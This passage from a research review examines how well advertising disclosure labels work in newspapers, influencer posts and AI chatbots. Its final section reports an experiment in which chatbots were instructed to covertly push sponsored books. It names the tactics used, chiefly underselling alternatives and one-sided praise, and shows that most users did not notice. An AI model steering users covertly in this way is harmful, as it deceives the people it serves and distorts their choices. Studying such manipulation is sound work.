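The path model offers a check on this. If naming the intent deepened people's understanding, it should also have lowered their liking for the brand. The difference in understanding, multiplied by the effect of understanding on liking, gives the expected change:

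(.449 − .203) × (−.326) ≈ −.080

Labels that named the intent had a larger effect on brand attitude (−.171) than other labels (−.094). The difference of −.077 is almost exactly the predicted size, but chance could also explain it, since only 11 effect sizes came from labels that named the intent.

People must also notice a label before it can inform them. *Zijn sponsorvermeldingen in televisieprogramma's effectief?* (2012) ("Are sponsorship disclosures in television programmes effective?") reports a Dutch experiment with 208 participants in which a label increased recognition and distrust only among viewers who could recall it. The comparison in the table also supports this. However, noticing the label made hardly any difference to understanding, with an average r of .267 where all participants had noticed it and .255 elsewhere.

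Noticing a label may matter less than these comparisons suggest. Experimenters assign labels at random, but they don't randomize who remembers them. Participants who remember a label are probably more attentive, and some of them would have recognized the advertising without it.

Television programmes in Britain and Belgium mark product placement with the letters "PP". Viewers who don't know what the letters stand for learn nothing about advertising from them. Boerman and van Reijmersdal recommend adding text that explains such a logo.

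### Labels before and after the content

People who think something has influenced them can try to undo the influence, which psychologists call flexible correction. They estimate the direction and size of the influence, then shift their answer the other way. A viewer who suspects she likes a soft drink only because the hero of a film drank it might rate it a little lower than she otherwise would.

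Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh (2013), in *Can Disclosures Lead Consumers to Resist Covert Persuasion?*, ran three experiments with subtle product placements. Without a warning, the placements could raise people's memory of the brand and their liking for it. In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants to avoid being influenced, and these participants corrected both their attitudes to the brand and what they said they remembered.

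The other two experiments replaced the instruction with an ordinary sponsorship label, shown either before or after the placement. In a television version, a three-second label stated that the show contained "scenes with paid product placement". In a blog version, a sentence stated that firms sponsored some of the site's news.

A label before the placement led people to correct their recall but not their attitudes. They still liked the brand as much as people who saw the placement without a label. A label after the placement led people to correct both their recall and their attitudes.

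In the measures that Boerman and van Reijmersdal list for the television version, the label had no significant effect on whether people recalled the placement, but its effect on whether they listed the brand depended on the timing. Participants had apparently not forgotten the brand. They may have left it off their lists because they thought it had come to mind only because of the show.

Questionnaires may miss some of the influence of persuasion, because people who correct their answers may still be affected. Chan and Sengupta found a gap between stated opinions and implicit liking in their experiments on flattery. Eisend and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly studied the implicit effects of disclosure labels.

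The meta-analysis also found that labels reduced brand attitude and credibility much more when they came after the content. These labels had an average effect of −.348 on brand attitude, compared with −.048 for other labels, and −.423 on credibility, compared with −.014. However, the meta-analysis almost certainly includes the experiments by Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh, so its results are not independent of theirs.

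The difference more likely arose because people felt tricked than because they better understood the persuasive intent. Labels after the content increased that understanding about as much as other labels did (average r of .278 compared with .254). Feeling tricked also fits Campbell's earlier account of advertising as an exchange, since viewers who see the label only at the end have already given their time and attention.

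Some experiments favour late labels, but Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens (2014) found that a label shown before or during a programme prepared viewers for the sponsored content and gave them enough time to recognize it and think about it critically. That critical thinking helped to lower their opinion of the brand. The labels in this study named the brand and said that the programme contained advertising, while the television label in Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh's experiments mentioned only "paid product placement". An early label may work better when it tells people which brand to look for, although neither set of experiments tested this.

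Early and late labels may suit different purposes. A late label makes people think less of a brand, but a viewer who wants to decide how carefully to watch needs to know beforehand. European rules require broadcasters to identify product placement at the start and end of a programme and again after each advertising break.

### When a label increases trust

A company that labels its advertising may look more honest than one that doesn't. *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* tested whether this impression of honesty can offset the distrust a label causes. In the experiment, 206 people in the Netherlands read a blog post about cycling safety that mentioned AXA, a brand of bicycle lights. For half of them, the words "this post is sponsored by AXA" appeared below the title.

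Across the whole sample, the label had no significant effect on people's liking for AXA or their intention to buy its lights. It also didn't make people more likely to call the post advertising. Many probably recognized it as advertising without the label, since the average recognition score for all participants was 5.5 out of 7.

Only 45% of the people who had seen the label could pick it out of a list afterwards. Of those who had seen no label, 84% correctly said so, which means at most 16% reported a label by mistake. Participants could therefore distinguish labelled posts from unlabelled ones to some extent, with a d′ (a measure of how well people tell two cases apart) of at least 0.9.

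The researchers then looked only at the 133 people who had correctly reported whether there was a label. In this group, the label affected liking for the brand in two opposite ways. It increased recognition of the post as advertising, which increased distrust and lowered liking by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. It also made the post seem more open about its sponsor, which reduced distrust and raised liking by about 0.16 points. The two effects did not differ significantly in strength.

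These results call for caution. The smaller group contained 47 of the 104 people who saw a label and 86 of the 102 who didn't, so random assignment no longer made the two sets of people comparable. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Still, Eisend and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in their path model. When they held recognition and understanding constant, a label slightly reduced resistance (coefficient −.069).

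### Experience with advertising

People can apply persuasion knowledge to a labelled message only if they already have some. In *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, Eisend and Tarrahi (2022) examined where that knowledge comes from. Using 140 papers with 162 data sets, they compared measures of consumers' persuasion knowledge with advertising spending.

Persuasion knowledge rose with advertising spending up to a point, then fell. The rise fits Friestad and Wright's view that people learn about persuasion through experience. The decline is harder to explain. People surrounded by advertising may stop paying attention to it, or more of the money may go into forms they don't recognize and so can't learn from. Advertising spending isn't randomly assigned, so something else about heavily advertised markets could also explain the pattern.

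Experience may also change how people respond to labels. In the meta-analysis of labels, the average effect on brand attitude was −.108, but the effect became less negative by .044 with each later year of data collection, so it may have been close to zero in the newest experiments. The effects on recognition and understanding showed no clear change over the same years.

People may have grown used to labels. A reader might feel deceived by her first sponsored blog post, but by her five hundredth she knows that bloggers earn money this way and doesn't hold it against the brand. She would still recognize the advertisement and understand its purpose. If so, the link between understanding and disliking in the path model may be weaker now than when researchers collected the data.

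### How far to trust the averages

Results varied across experiments by more than chance can explain. Eisend and colleagues measured this variation with a statistic called Q, which should roughly equal the number of effect sizes minus one if every experiment measured the same true effect. For recognition, Q should have been about 49, but it was 10,020. The average of .255 therefore doesn't describe a typical label, because some labels had large effects and others had almost none. Labels helped children and adolescents recognize advertising far less than they helped adults.

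The comparisons between kinds of label explain some of this disagreement, but some of their results may be due to chance. Eisend and colleagues made about a hundred comparisons and found 15 significant differences, when about five would be expected by chance alone. They also tested each feature separately, so if the experiments with late labels also differed in their audiences or products, those differences could account for part of the apparent effect of timing.

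Unpublished experiments could distort the averages too, since clear effects are easier to publish than null results. The main check was the fail-safe N, the number of missing null results needed to make an average no longer significant. It was 2,400 for brand attitude and 14,982 for recognition. These numbers offer limited reassurance because the calculation assumes that the missing results average zero, and far fewer would be enough if some of them pointed the other way. The fail-safe N also doesn't show how large the effect would be if the missing results were included.

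Eisend and colleagues also compared published with unpublished papers and found an average difference of .034, with a standard error of .054. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −.07 to .14. A bias near the top of that range would be larger than the average effect on brand attitude.

Most outcomes were also self-reported, often in answer to questions about a label people had just seen, and people who say they intend to buy something may not buy it. The main outcomes concern how people judged sponsored content, so they can't show whether labels make people better at distinguishing it from unpaid content.

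The researchers stopped collecting papers in December 2019, so the averages include no experiments on labels in today's AI chatbots' answers. Nobody appears to have published a newer meta-analysis of disclosure labels. Pan, Blut and colleagues combined 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers in *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (2024) and drew on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, but they studied what makes influencers' posts effective rather than what labels do.

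## Influencer marketing: experiments and audits of real posts

Companies pay influencers, people with large social media followings, to promote products. Suppose an influencer posts a photo of her breakfast on a hotel balcony and writes that she never wants to leave. She may have paid for the room herself, or the hotel may have given it to her in return for the post. The photo, caption and account would look the same in both cases.

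A careful newspaper reader might notice a change of tone in sponsored articles because the paper's staff don't write them, but an influencer writes her paid and unpaid posts herself, in the same voice. *This Post Is Sponsored* cites Lueck's analysis of Kim Kardashian's Facebook page, where at least 44% of the posts endorsed a product. In 60% of these endorsements, the product was part of a personal story.

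Followers also often feel that they know an influencer who has never heard of them, a one-sided familiarity that researchers call "parasocial". Pergelova and Hachey (2023), in *#Sponsored*, explain that influencers build trust over time by regularly sharing personal stories and opinions, and that advertisers then use this trust.

A follower who sees an actor drinking a certain coffee tends to infer that he likes it, even if a company pays him to drink it. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. The follower is unlikely to make the same mistake about a post from the coffee company, because she knows why a company praises its own coffee.

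### David Beckham's coffee

If this is right, a label should matter more on a celebrity's post than on a company's. Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa tested this in *This Post Is Sponsored* with 409 people in the Netherlands. Each person saw a screenshot of a Facebook newsfeed with one post, a photo of the former footballer David Beckham drinking from a cup marked with the coffee brand Illy's name. The post came from either Beckham ("Starting the day with a nice cup of coffee!") or Illy, with or without Facebook's "Sponsored" label. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the post was advertising, from 1 to 7.

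| Source of the post | No label | Label that participants remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Illy | 6.07 | 6.13 |
| Beckham | 4.98 | 6.07 |

The label made no clear difference to Illy's post, which people already recognized as advertising. It raised the rating of Beckham's post by about a point, to the level of Illy's.

However, the table leaves out everyone who didn't remember the label. When the researchers showed participants a picture of the badge, 133 of the 225 people whose post had included it (59%) did not recognize it. Of the 184 people whose post had no label, 15 (8%) said they had seen one.

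The people who remembered the label may just have been more attentive. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction for this self-selection and got the same results. A simpler check, which preserves the random assignment, is to compare everyone who saw a label with everyone who didn't. Based on the published averages, the ratings were about 5.65 with the label and 5.52 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison combines the two sources, so the effect on Beckham's post alone may have been larger, but it was probably much smaller than the table suggests.

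Even without a label, Beckham's breakfast post scored above the midpoint of the scale, so many people suspected an advertisement. The experiment made this fairly easy because the feed contained no other posts, the brand's name was on the cup, and few people believe that a celebrity shows a product without a commercial motive. A post by a friendlier, less famous influencer in a feed with fifty other posts would probably arouse less suspicion.

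Among people who remembered the label on Beckham's post, those who recognized the post as advertising tended to distrust it more, and those who distrusted it more tended to be less willing to like, share or comment on it. Through these steps, the label reduced willingness by an estimated 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to share the post was low overall, averaging 2.27.

### Instagram's label and hashtags

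Instagram's standard label, "Paid Partnership", appears at the top of a post. Pergelova and Hachey cite research by Boerman (2020) in which this label increased recognition of advertising. They also cite an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which more people recognized an influencer's post as advertising when the label said "paid ad" than when it said "sponsored" or "sp" or when there was no label.

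Followers who recognize an influencer's advertisement may still not resist it. Pergelova and Hachey used focus groups and a survey to identify three things that can weaken the link between recognition and resistance: trust in the influencer, followers' overconfidence in their ability to cope with advertising, and the impression that the influencer is open about her sponsors.

Many influencers disclose sponsorship only with hashtags, such as #ad at the end of the caption. In *Effects of social media sponsorship disclosure on adolescents’ advertising literacy*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe this as the most common form of disclosure and compare it with a fuller one. In 2022, they showed 3,149 pupils aged 15 to 18 at 36 schools in Taiwan a post about a birthday party. The photo had a can of Heineken 0.0, an alcohol-free beer, in the middle of the table, and the caption described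 its taste and noted that it doesn't cause hangovers.

One group of pupils saw the post without a label. A second group saw it with hashtags at the end, and a third saw it with similar hashtags and the opening sentence "This post is sponsored by @Heineken". The pupils then answered a yes-or-no question about whether the post was an advertisement.

| Label | Pupils who said it was an advertisement |
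|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Hashtags at the end | 69% |
| Opening sentence and hashtags | 80% |

The opening sentence clearly helped, but a fifth of the pupils who saw it still said the post was not an advertisement. Hashtags alone added about four percentage points, with a margin of error nearly as large.

The 65% recognition rate without a label is far above the 9% for a sponsored news article in the American national experiment. Much of the gap probably arises because the pupils answered a yes-or-no question about one post that discussed a branded drink in some detail. None of them saw an ordinary post, so the experiment can't show whether they could tell an advertisement from a friend's enthusiasm for a product.

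The pupils who recognized the advertisement were also more critical of it, and the more critical pupils were less interested in buying the drink. These are correlations, so dislike of the drink may have come first.

### Children and teenagers

In the pooled experiments, labels improved recognition of advertising less among children and adolescents than among adults. Eisend and colleagues found an average effect of r = .300 for adults and .019 for minors. If half of all participants recognized the advertising, that would mean 65% of adults recognized it with a label and 35% without one, compared with 51% and 49% of minors. Yet children seem to need labels most, because persuasion knowledge grows over a lifetime and influencers reach many of them every day.

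The figure for minors comes from only ten effect sizes and is hard to reconcile with another result in the same meta-analysis. Labels increased minors' understanding of persuasive intent by .192, which did not differ significantly from the .271 for adults. If people must recognize an advertisement before they can understand its purpose, a label that doesn't improve recognition should do little to improve understanding. Some of the questions may not have measured what the researchers intended, or the few studies of each outcome may have used very different labels and age groups.

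Age seems to matter within this group. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* reports an experiment with 406 Dutch pupils who watched a real video by a well-known YouTuber. Three of his ten tips for making life easier involved the soft drink Fanta, which had sponsored the video. For the first ten seconds, some pupils saw a line of text saying that he was paid to promote Fanta. Others saw the same line with the words "to make you like Fanta" added, and the rest saw no text.

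The pupils answered questions on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers compared those aged 12 and 13 with those aged 14 to 16, whose average age was just over 14.

| Measure and age | No label | "Paid to promote" | "Paid to promote … to make you like Fanta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of advertising, 12–13 | 3.55 | 3.65 | 4.08 |
| Recognition of advertising, 14–16 | 3.01 | 4.12 | 4.16 |
| Understanding of intent, 12–13 | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.90 |
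| Understanding of intent, 14–16 | 2.86 | 3.73 | 3.98 |

A short label disclosing that Fanta had paid was enough for the older pupils. A longer label that also explained what the payment was for added little, apparently because they could work that out themselves. The younger pupils gained almost nothing from the short label and responded only to the longer one. A 12-year-old may know that someone paid the YouTuber without seeing why that should change what she thinks of the video.

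The younger pupils' gain in understanding may be partly due to the label's wording, since one of the questions was whether the video was made "to make people like Fanta", which is nearly what the label said. But their recognition also rose, and the recognition questions did not repeat the added words.

Without a label, the younger pupils were more inclined than the older ones to say the video was advertising. This is the opposite of what we would expect if persuasion knowledge simply grew with age. The younger pupils may have been more willing to answer yes in general. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody watched a video without a sponsor.

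About half of the pupils who saw a label could pick it out afterwards (55% for the short label, 48% for the long one). The labels did not affect how much pupils wanted to buy Fanta. In the older group, the short label lowered liking for Fanta and the YouTuber by only about 0.04 points on the six-point scale, through recognition and criticism.

Converting these results to correlations makes them easier to compare with the pooled ones. The conversions are rough because they assume groups of equal size and, unlike the pooled figures, don't correct for unreliable measurement.

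| Audience | Label | Effect on recognition (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, pooled | Various | .300 |
| Children and adolescents, pooled | Various | .019 |
| Dutch pupils, 12–13 | "Paid to promote" | about .03 |
| Dutch pupils, 12–13 | Payment and purpose | about .19 |
| Dutch pupils, 14–16 | "Paid to promote" | about .40 |
| Dutch pupils, 14–16 | Payment and purpose | about .41 |
| Taiwanese pupils, 15–18 | Hashtags only | about .05 |
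| Taiwanese pupils, 15–18 | Opening sentence and hashtags | about .17 |

Labels can help minors, although the pooled figure for minors is close to the results for the weakest pairings of label and age group, which were a short label for 12-year-olds and hashtags for older teenagers. A plain sentence at the start helped teenagers in both countries, and even the youngest pupils benefited when the sentence gave the reason for the payment.

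### Posts without labels

A follower can't notice a label that the influencer never added. If s is the share of paid posts that carry a label, the rate at which people recognize paid posts overall is

overall rate = s × rate with a label + (1 − s) × rate without a label

Suppose a quarter of paid posts carried a full label, and people recognized paid posts as often as the Taiwanese pupils did, 80% of the time with a full label and 65% without one. The overall recognition rate would be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 65%, or about 69%. An experimenter who tested only fully labelled posts would report 80%.

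The gap is probably wider outside the laboratory. Experimenters make an unlabelled version by removing the label from a post that looks like an advertisement, so the can of beer stays in the middle of the table. An influencer who wants to hide a payment can also move the can to the edge of the photo and leave out the remark about hangovers. Recognition rates for unlabelled posts in the laboratory are therefore probably higher than the rates for posts whose makers have tried to hide the payment.

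To estimate s, researchers have to audit real accounts and know which posts companies have paid for. *How TikTok Influencers Disclose Food and Beverage Brand Partnerships*, a descriptive study of real videos, lists the lack of this information among its limitations. The researchers could see whether an influencer had disclosed a relationship with a brand, but when a video had no disclosure, they couldn't tell whether a relationship existed. They also used a convenience sample of accounts and posts that were easy to collect, so their results may not hold for TikTok in general.

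Uncertainty about which posts were paid for can greatly change an audit's result. An auditor might find 100 videos praising a snack, 30 of them with a disclosure label. If the company paid for all 100, the influencers disclosed 30% of their paid videos. If it paid for only 40, including the 30 labeled ones, they disclosed 75%. The company and the influencers know which videos were paid for, but the auditor can't tell from the videos alone.

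### How annotators identify an unlabelled advertisement

One way around the problem is to have trained people judge each post on the evidence in it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CHASM*, did this for Rednote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese platform where people share product tips, travel advice and scenes from daily life. In September and October 2024, they collected public posts through three new accounts with no browsing history and removed any labeled as advertising. The resulting data set has 4,992 posts with their images and comments.

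The annotators were five students who used Rednote for more than an hour a day. Before starting, they had to score at least 95% on a test of 20 posts, which they could retake. They worked from a list of 13 signs of covert advertising, which fall roughly into three groups:

- A way to buy: a price, a shop's address, a purchase link in an image or in the comments, or an invitation to send a private message or join a group.
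- Sales language: a clickbait title, phrases such as "best of the year", a formal tone, and little or no mention of drawbacks.
- A narrow focus: one product or brand at the centre of the post, with the name repeated in the text and images. People who share their own experience more often compare several brands.

Other signs include popular but unrelated tags, and comments from users complaining that the post is an advertisement. Some of the best evidence is in these comments, but a person scrolling through her feed may never open them, and they may not have been written yet when she sees the post. Zheng and colleagues argue that a post's classification should be able to change as comments arrive.

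The annotators classified 612 posts (12.3%) as covert advertisements and 1,127 as ordinary posts about products, so about a third of the product posts were judged to be advertising. That share is not a good estimate for Rednote as a whole, since the researchers deliberately included many genuine recommendations that resemble advertisements.

Even with the list, annotators often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

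κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotators' initial kappa was 0.65, on a scale where 0 means they agreed only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agreed. For example, if they would have agreed on 60% of posts by chance, a kappa of 0.65 means they agreed on 86%.

The researchers also hid 50 test posts, whose answers they had settled among themselves, in the annotators' work. Single annotators got 78% of them right. The researchers then had three annotators, at least one of them experienced, vote on every post about a product, and accuracy rose to 94%. Three people who each had a 78% chance of being right, and who made their mistakes independently, would reach about 88% by majority vote:

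0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 ≈ 0.88

With 50 test posts, the difference between 88% and 94% is only three posts, so voting alone might explain most of the improvement.

These figures don't measure how often the annotators were right about whether a post was paid for. Zheng and colleagues define a covert advertisement as one whose author expects money from the brand, but neither they nor the annotators could see whether a brand had paid. If the influencer on the hotel balcony named no price, posted no link and complained about the pillows, the annotators would probably have classified her post as genuine, and that label would count as correct in the data set. The posts labeled as covert advertisements are therefore those with visible signs of advertising, and the best-hidden advertisements may be labeled as ordinary posts.

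Ordinary users would very likely do worse than the annotators, because they have no list of signs to look for, they don't study each post and its comments, and nobody has told them that some of the posts are advertisements.

### How well AI models did

Zheng and colleagues gave the posts to 15 AI models that can read both text and images, and asked each one to answer 1 for an advertisement or 0 for anything else. They report recall, which is the same as the hit rate, and precision, the share of flagged posts that the annotators had also classified as advertisements. They combine the two in the F1 score:

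F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published scores and the share of advertisements in the data set. As before, d′ measures how well a judge tells the two kinds of post apart.

| Model | Hit rate | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 84% | 46% | 0.60 | about 13% | about 2.1 |
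| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no examples | 92% | 27% | 0.42 | about 34% | about 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with examples | 98% | 36% | 0.53 | about 24% | about 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no examples | 38% | 47% | 0.42 | about 6% | about 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the data | 73% | 78% | 0.76 | about 3% | about 2.5 |

GPT-4o had the best F1 score of the models without extra training, but annotators judged that more than half of the posts it flagged were not advertisements. The researchers concluded that none of these models was reliable enough. After training on the annotated posts, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went from missing most of the advertisements to finding nearly three quarters of them, with few false alarms.

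With an example of each kind of post in its instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro told advertisements from other posts about as well as the trained model did, and perhaps better. Its F1 score was lower because it labeled posts as advertisements so readily. A stricter threshold might have fixed much of this, but the models could answer only 1 or 0. The estimate of d′, which measures how well the model told the posts apart, is sensitive to small changes in the hit rate. It would fall to about 2.5 if the hit rate were 96% instead of 98%.

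Giving the models the annotators' criteria did not help. When the researchers added detailed guidelines to GPT-4o's instructions, its hit rate fell from 84% to 67% and its precision rose only from 46% to 48%.

The researchers also examined a sample of errors. Of GPT-4o's 46 errors, 22 were flagging posts without enough evidence, including six posts that had nothing to do with a product. Of the trained model's 34 errors, 12 came from missing a clue in the comments. The trained model also did clearly worse when the researchers retrained it without the comments or without the images.

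All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may score higher. But a better model would still learn to match the annotators' labels, including their mistakes about who was paid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that platforms add evidence that outsiders lack, such as an author's earlier posts and how often users report that author.

Precision also depends on how common covert advertisements are. They made up 12.3% of this data set. If they made up 3% of a platform's posts and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 17% of the posts GPT-4o flagged would be advertisements, compared with about 44% of those the trained model flagged. The researchers recommend that a person review each case before a platform punishes anyone.

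## Experiments with chatbots that promote products

If the woman who read the mattress article asked a chatbot which mattress would suit her bad back, she might get a few friendly paragraphs comparing three mattresses and recommending one. The answer might look the same whether or not a company had paid for the recommendation. In the largest experiment on this kind of promotion, fewer than one in four people noticed any bias, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to push the sponsored product hard.

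### Advertising in AI assistants in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was reluctant to adopt advertising. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling". A year later he was no longer completely opposed to ads, but he said it would be "catastrophic" to let advertisers pay for a better place in ChatGPT's recommendations.

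In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to American adults who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. The ads appeared below the answer, visually separate and labeled "sponsored." OpenAI matched them to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats. It had promised that ads would not influence the answers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reported in January. It had also announced plans for ads that users could ask questions about before buying.

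The business has grown quickly. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the totals so far at more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes a newer format that appears while ChatGPT processes a request. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) pictures such an ad appearing while ChatGPT generates an image.

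Sponsored newspaper articles and paid search links each have their own space on the page, so a reader can in principle see where the advertising starts and stops. A recommendation inside a chatbot's answer has no such boundary. The same model writes the helpful sentences and the promotional ones in the same voice, and the promotion may lie in which products it mentions, in what order, and how warmly it describes each one. Users can't compare the answer with the one they would have received without a sponsor, because the model never generated it.

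Researchers have mostly studied promotion that is mixed into a chatbot's answer. Their results therefore suggest what could happen if a company allowed sponsored content in the answer itself, and don't measure the effect of ChatGPT's present ads, which are separate from its answers.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. The researchers preregistered both experiments, publishing their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles priced between $3 and $10, expecting to receive it afterwards. Most participants finished the study in about 11 minutes.

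A computer secretly chose one in five of the books on display at random and marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and people who chose without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. A rate well above 20% shows steering, which means pushing a user towards an option someone else has chosen.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. Whenever someone asked for suggestions, the model searched the catalogue and showed a swipeable row of five books.

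In one chat condition, the sponsored book came first in the row, but every book kept its original catalogue description. In the other three, the model wrote the descriptions itself, under instructions to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products". These three conditions differed in how open the selling was:

- In the hard sell, the model pushed the sponsored books without restraint, but the researchers forbade it to mention that they were sponsored.
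- In the labelled hard sell, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
- In the subtle sell, the researchers told the model to persuade people without making them suspicious, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
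| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, hard sell | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled hard sell | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, subtle sell | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each condition had about 400 participants, so the margin of error for the choices is four or five percentage points. Placement alone had little effect. The search page's 22.4% could be chance, and the neutral chat's 26.8% is above 20% but isn't clearly higher than the search page's figure. Talking to a chatbot therefore doesn't seem to make people much easier to steer than searching does. The large increase came when the model was instructed to sell.

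### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of every book from their session and marked the ones the system had seemed to favour.

The detection score combines the two answers by averaging, over everyone in the condition, the share of each person's marked books that were sponsored. A person who reported no bias counts as zero. Suppose two people in a group of ten report bias. One marks a single book, which was sponsored, and scores 100%. The other marks two books, one of them sponsored, and scores 50%. The remaining eight score zero, so the group's detection score is 15%, even though 20% of its members reported bias.

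A low score could therefore mean that few people noticed the promotion, or that many noticed it but misidentified which books were being promoted. Salvi and colleagues also report the two parts of the score separately.

| Condition | Reported any bias | Share of the books they marked that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 10.7% | 37.6% |
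| Chat, hard sell | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chat, labelled hard sell | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Chat, subtle sell | 14.6% | 68.0% |

Multiplying the two columns gives roughly the detection score. For the hard sell, this is 0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179. The scores were low because most people did not notice the selling. Those who did usually identified which book the model was selling.

In the first two conditions, about 11% of people said the recommendations were biased, but on the search page they marked sponsored books hardly more often than the 20% expected from guessing. Many of them were probably reacting to something else, such as results that didn't match their taste. If about one person in nine reports bias when there is little sign of it, the 14.6% who reported it after the subtle sales pitch are weak evidence that people recognized the persuasion. The difference between 14.6% and 10.7% could be due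 to chance.

Some people did notice the promotion, however. They marked sponsored books far more often than they would have by guessing, and detection scores were clearly higher for the subtle sell than for the neutral chat. A report that names the favoured product is better evidence of steering than a general complaint of bias.

The hard sell must have influenced at least 12% of participants without their reporting any bias. It raised the share who chose a sponsored book by about 34 percentage points over the neutral chat, so it changed the choices of at least that share of participants. Only 22% reported any bias, which leaves 12% even if the hard sell changed the choice of everyone who reported it. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the people who noticed may have ignored the model's advice.

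With the subtle sell, the model changed the choices of at least 14% of participants, and about 15% reported bias. The same subtraction therefore gives no minimum for how many were swayed without noticing. The two groups could in theory be the same people, but that would be surprising, because the selling would then have worked almost only on those who noticed it.

### What the label did

Warning people that the chatbot would promote certain books, and then showing the word "Sponsored" beside those books, raised the share who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. Still, 60% of the people who saw both said they had noticed no bias.

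The wording of the question may explain part of this. A shopper can see a label, understand that someone has paid, and still think the advice was fair. If she regards ads as a normal part of a shop, she may truthfully say that she noticed no bias. The question didn't ask whether any of the books were advertised, so more than 40% may have recognized the advertising. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label but didn't use it when they judged what the chatbot told them.

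The label had less effect on choices. The share who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label than without, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had predicted a clear reduction, and their data don't rule one out, because the plausible range runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The labelled condition was also part of the second experiment, which began two weeks after the first ended, so the comparison wasn't fully randomized.

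In the pooled experiments on other media, labels likewise changed recognition more than they changed liking or intentions. Unlike a printed newspaper page, however, a chatbot can respond to the label and explain it away. In the labelled condition, the models used almost exactly the same tactics as in the ordinary hard sell, but they sometimes also presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### How the models sold the books

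The researchers read a sample of conversations and listed 11 tactics the models had used. Six made a book sound better, for example by praising it beyond what the catalogue justified or by citing its popularity, and the other five made a book sound worse. Three newer AI models then checked every book description in the 1,207 persuasive conversations for each tactic, and the researchers counted a tactic as present only when all three detected it. On a test sample, the results closely matched human coders' judgements.

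In the hard sell, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They rarely made outright false claims about a book, such as inventing an award.

However, praise did not predict what people chose. The researchers compared conversations where a model used a tactic one-sidedly with conversations where it treated all the books alike. Three tactics, when used one-sidedly, were associated with more choices of a sponsored book. The last column gives the estimated difference between wholly one-sided and wholly even-handed use.

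| Tactic | Extra use in the hard sell | Extra use in the subtle sell | Associated rise in sponsored choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings about the other books | 55 points | 38 points | 21 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions of the other books | 42 points | 8 points | 19 points |
| Tying the sponsored book to the user's own tastes | 65 points | 33 points | 12 points |

The two strongest predictors both involve underselling the alternatives. In the hard sell, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. A shopper might read a warm paragraph about the sponsored novel but learn only that another book is "a collection of cosmic horror short stories".

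This kind of selling may be hard to notice because a dull description makes the book itself seem dull. To recognize the tactic, a shopper would have to suspect that the model could have written something better, without having seen the original catalogue text. Diners who found no hygiene grade on a restaurant's page had a similar problem, and many inferred little from its absence. Even the two researchers who coded the descriptions agreed less often about flat descriptions than about any other tactic. Caveats help the seller in a different way, because a shop assistant who admits that a book "is not for everyone" sounds honest, and a shopper may trust her more for it.

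These are plausible explanations that the experiment didn't test. Salvi and colleagues didn't report whether people who met more underselling noticed less. The evidence that underselling drove people's choices also has weaknesses:

- The models chose their own tactics. If a user already liked the sponsored book, the model may have found it easier to dismiss the rest, and the tactic would then look more powerful than it was.
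- Nearly every hard-sell conversation contained one-sided praise, so there were few conversations without it to compare. Praise may have mattered a good deal without showing up in the analysis.
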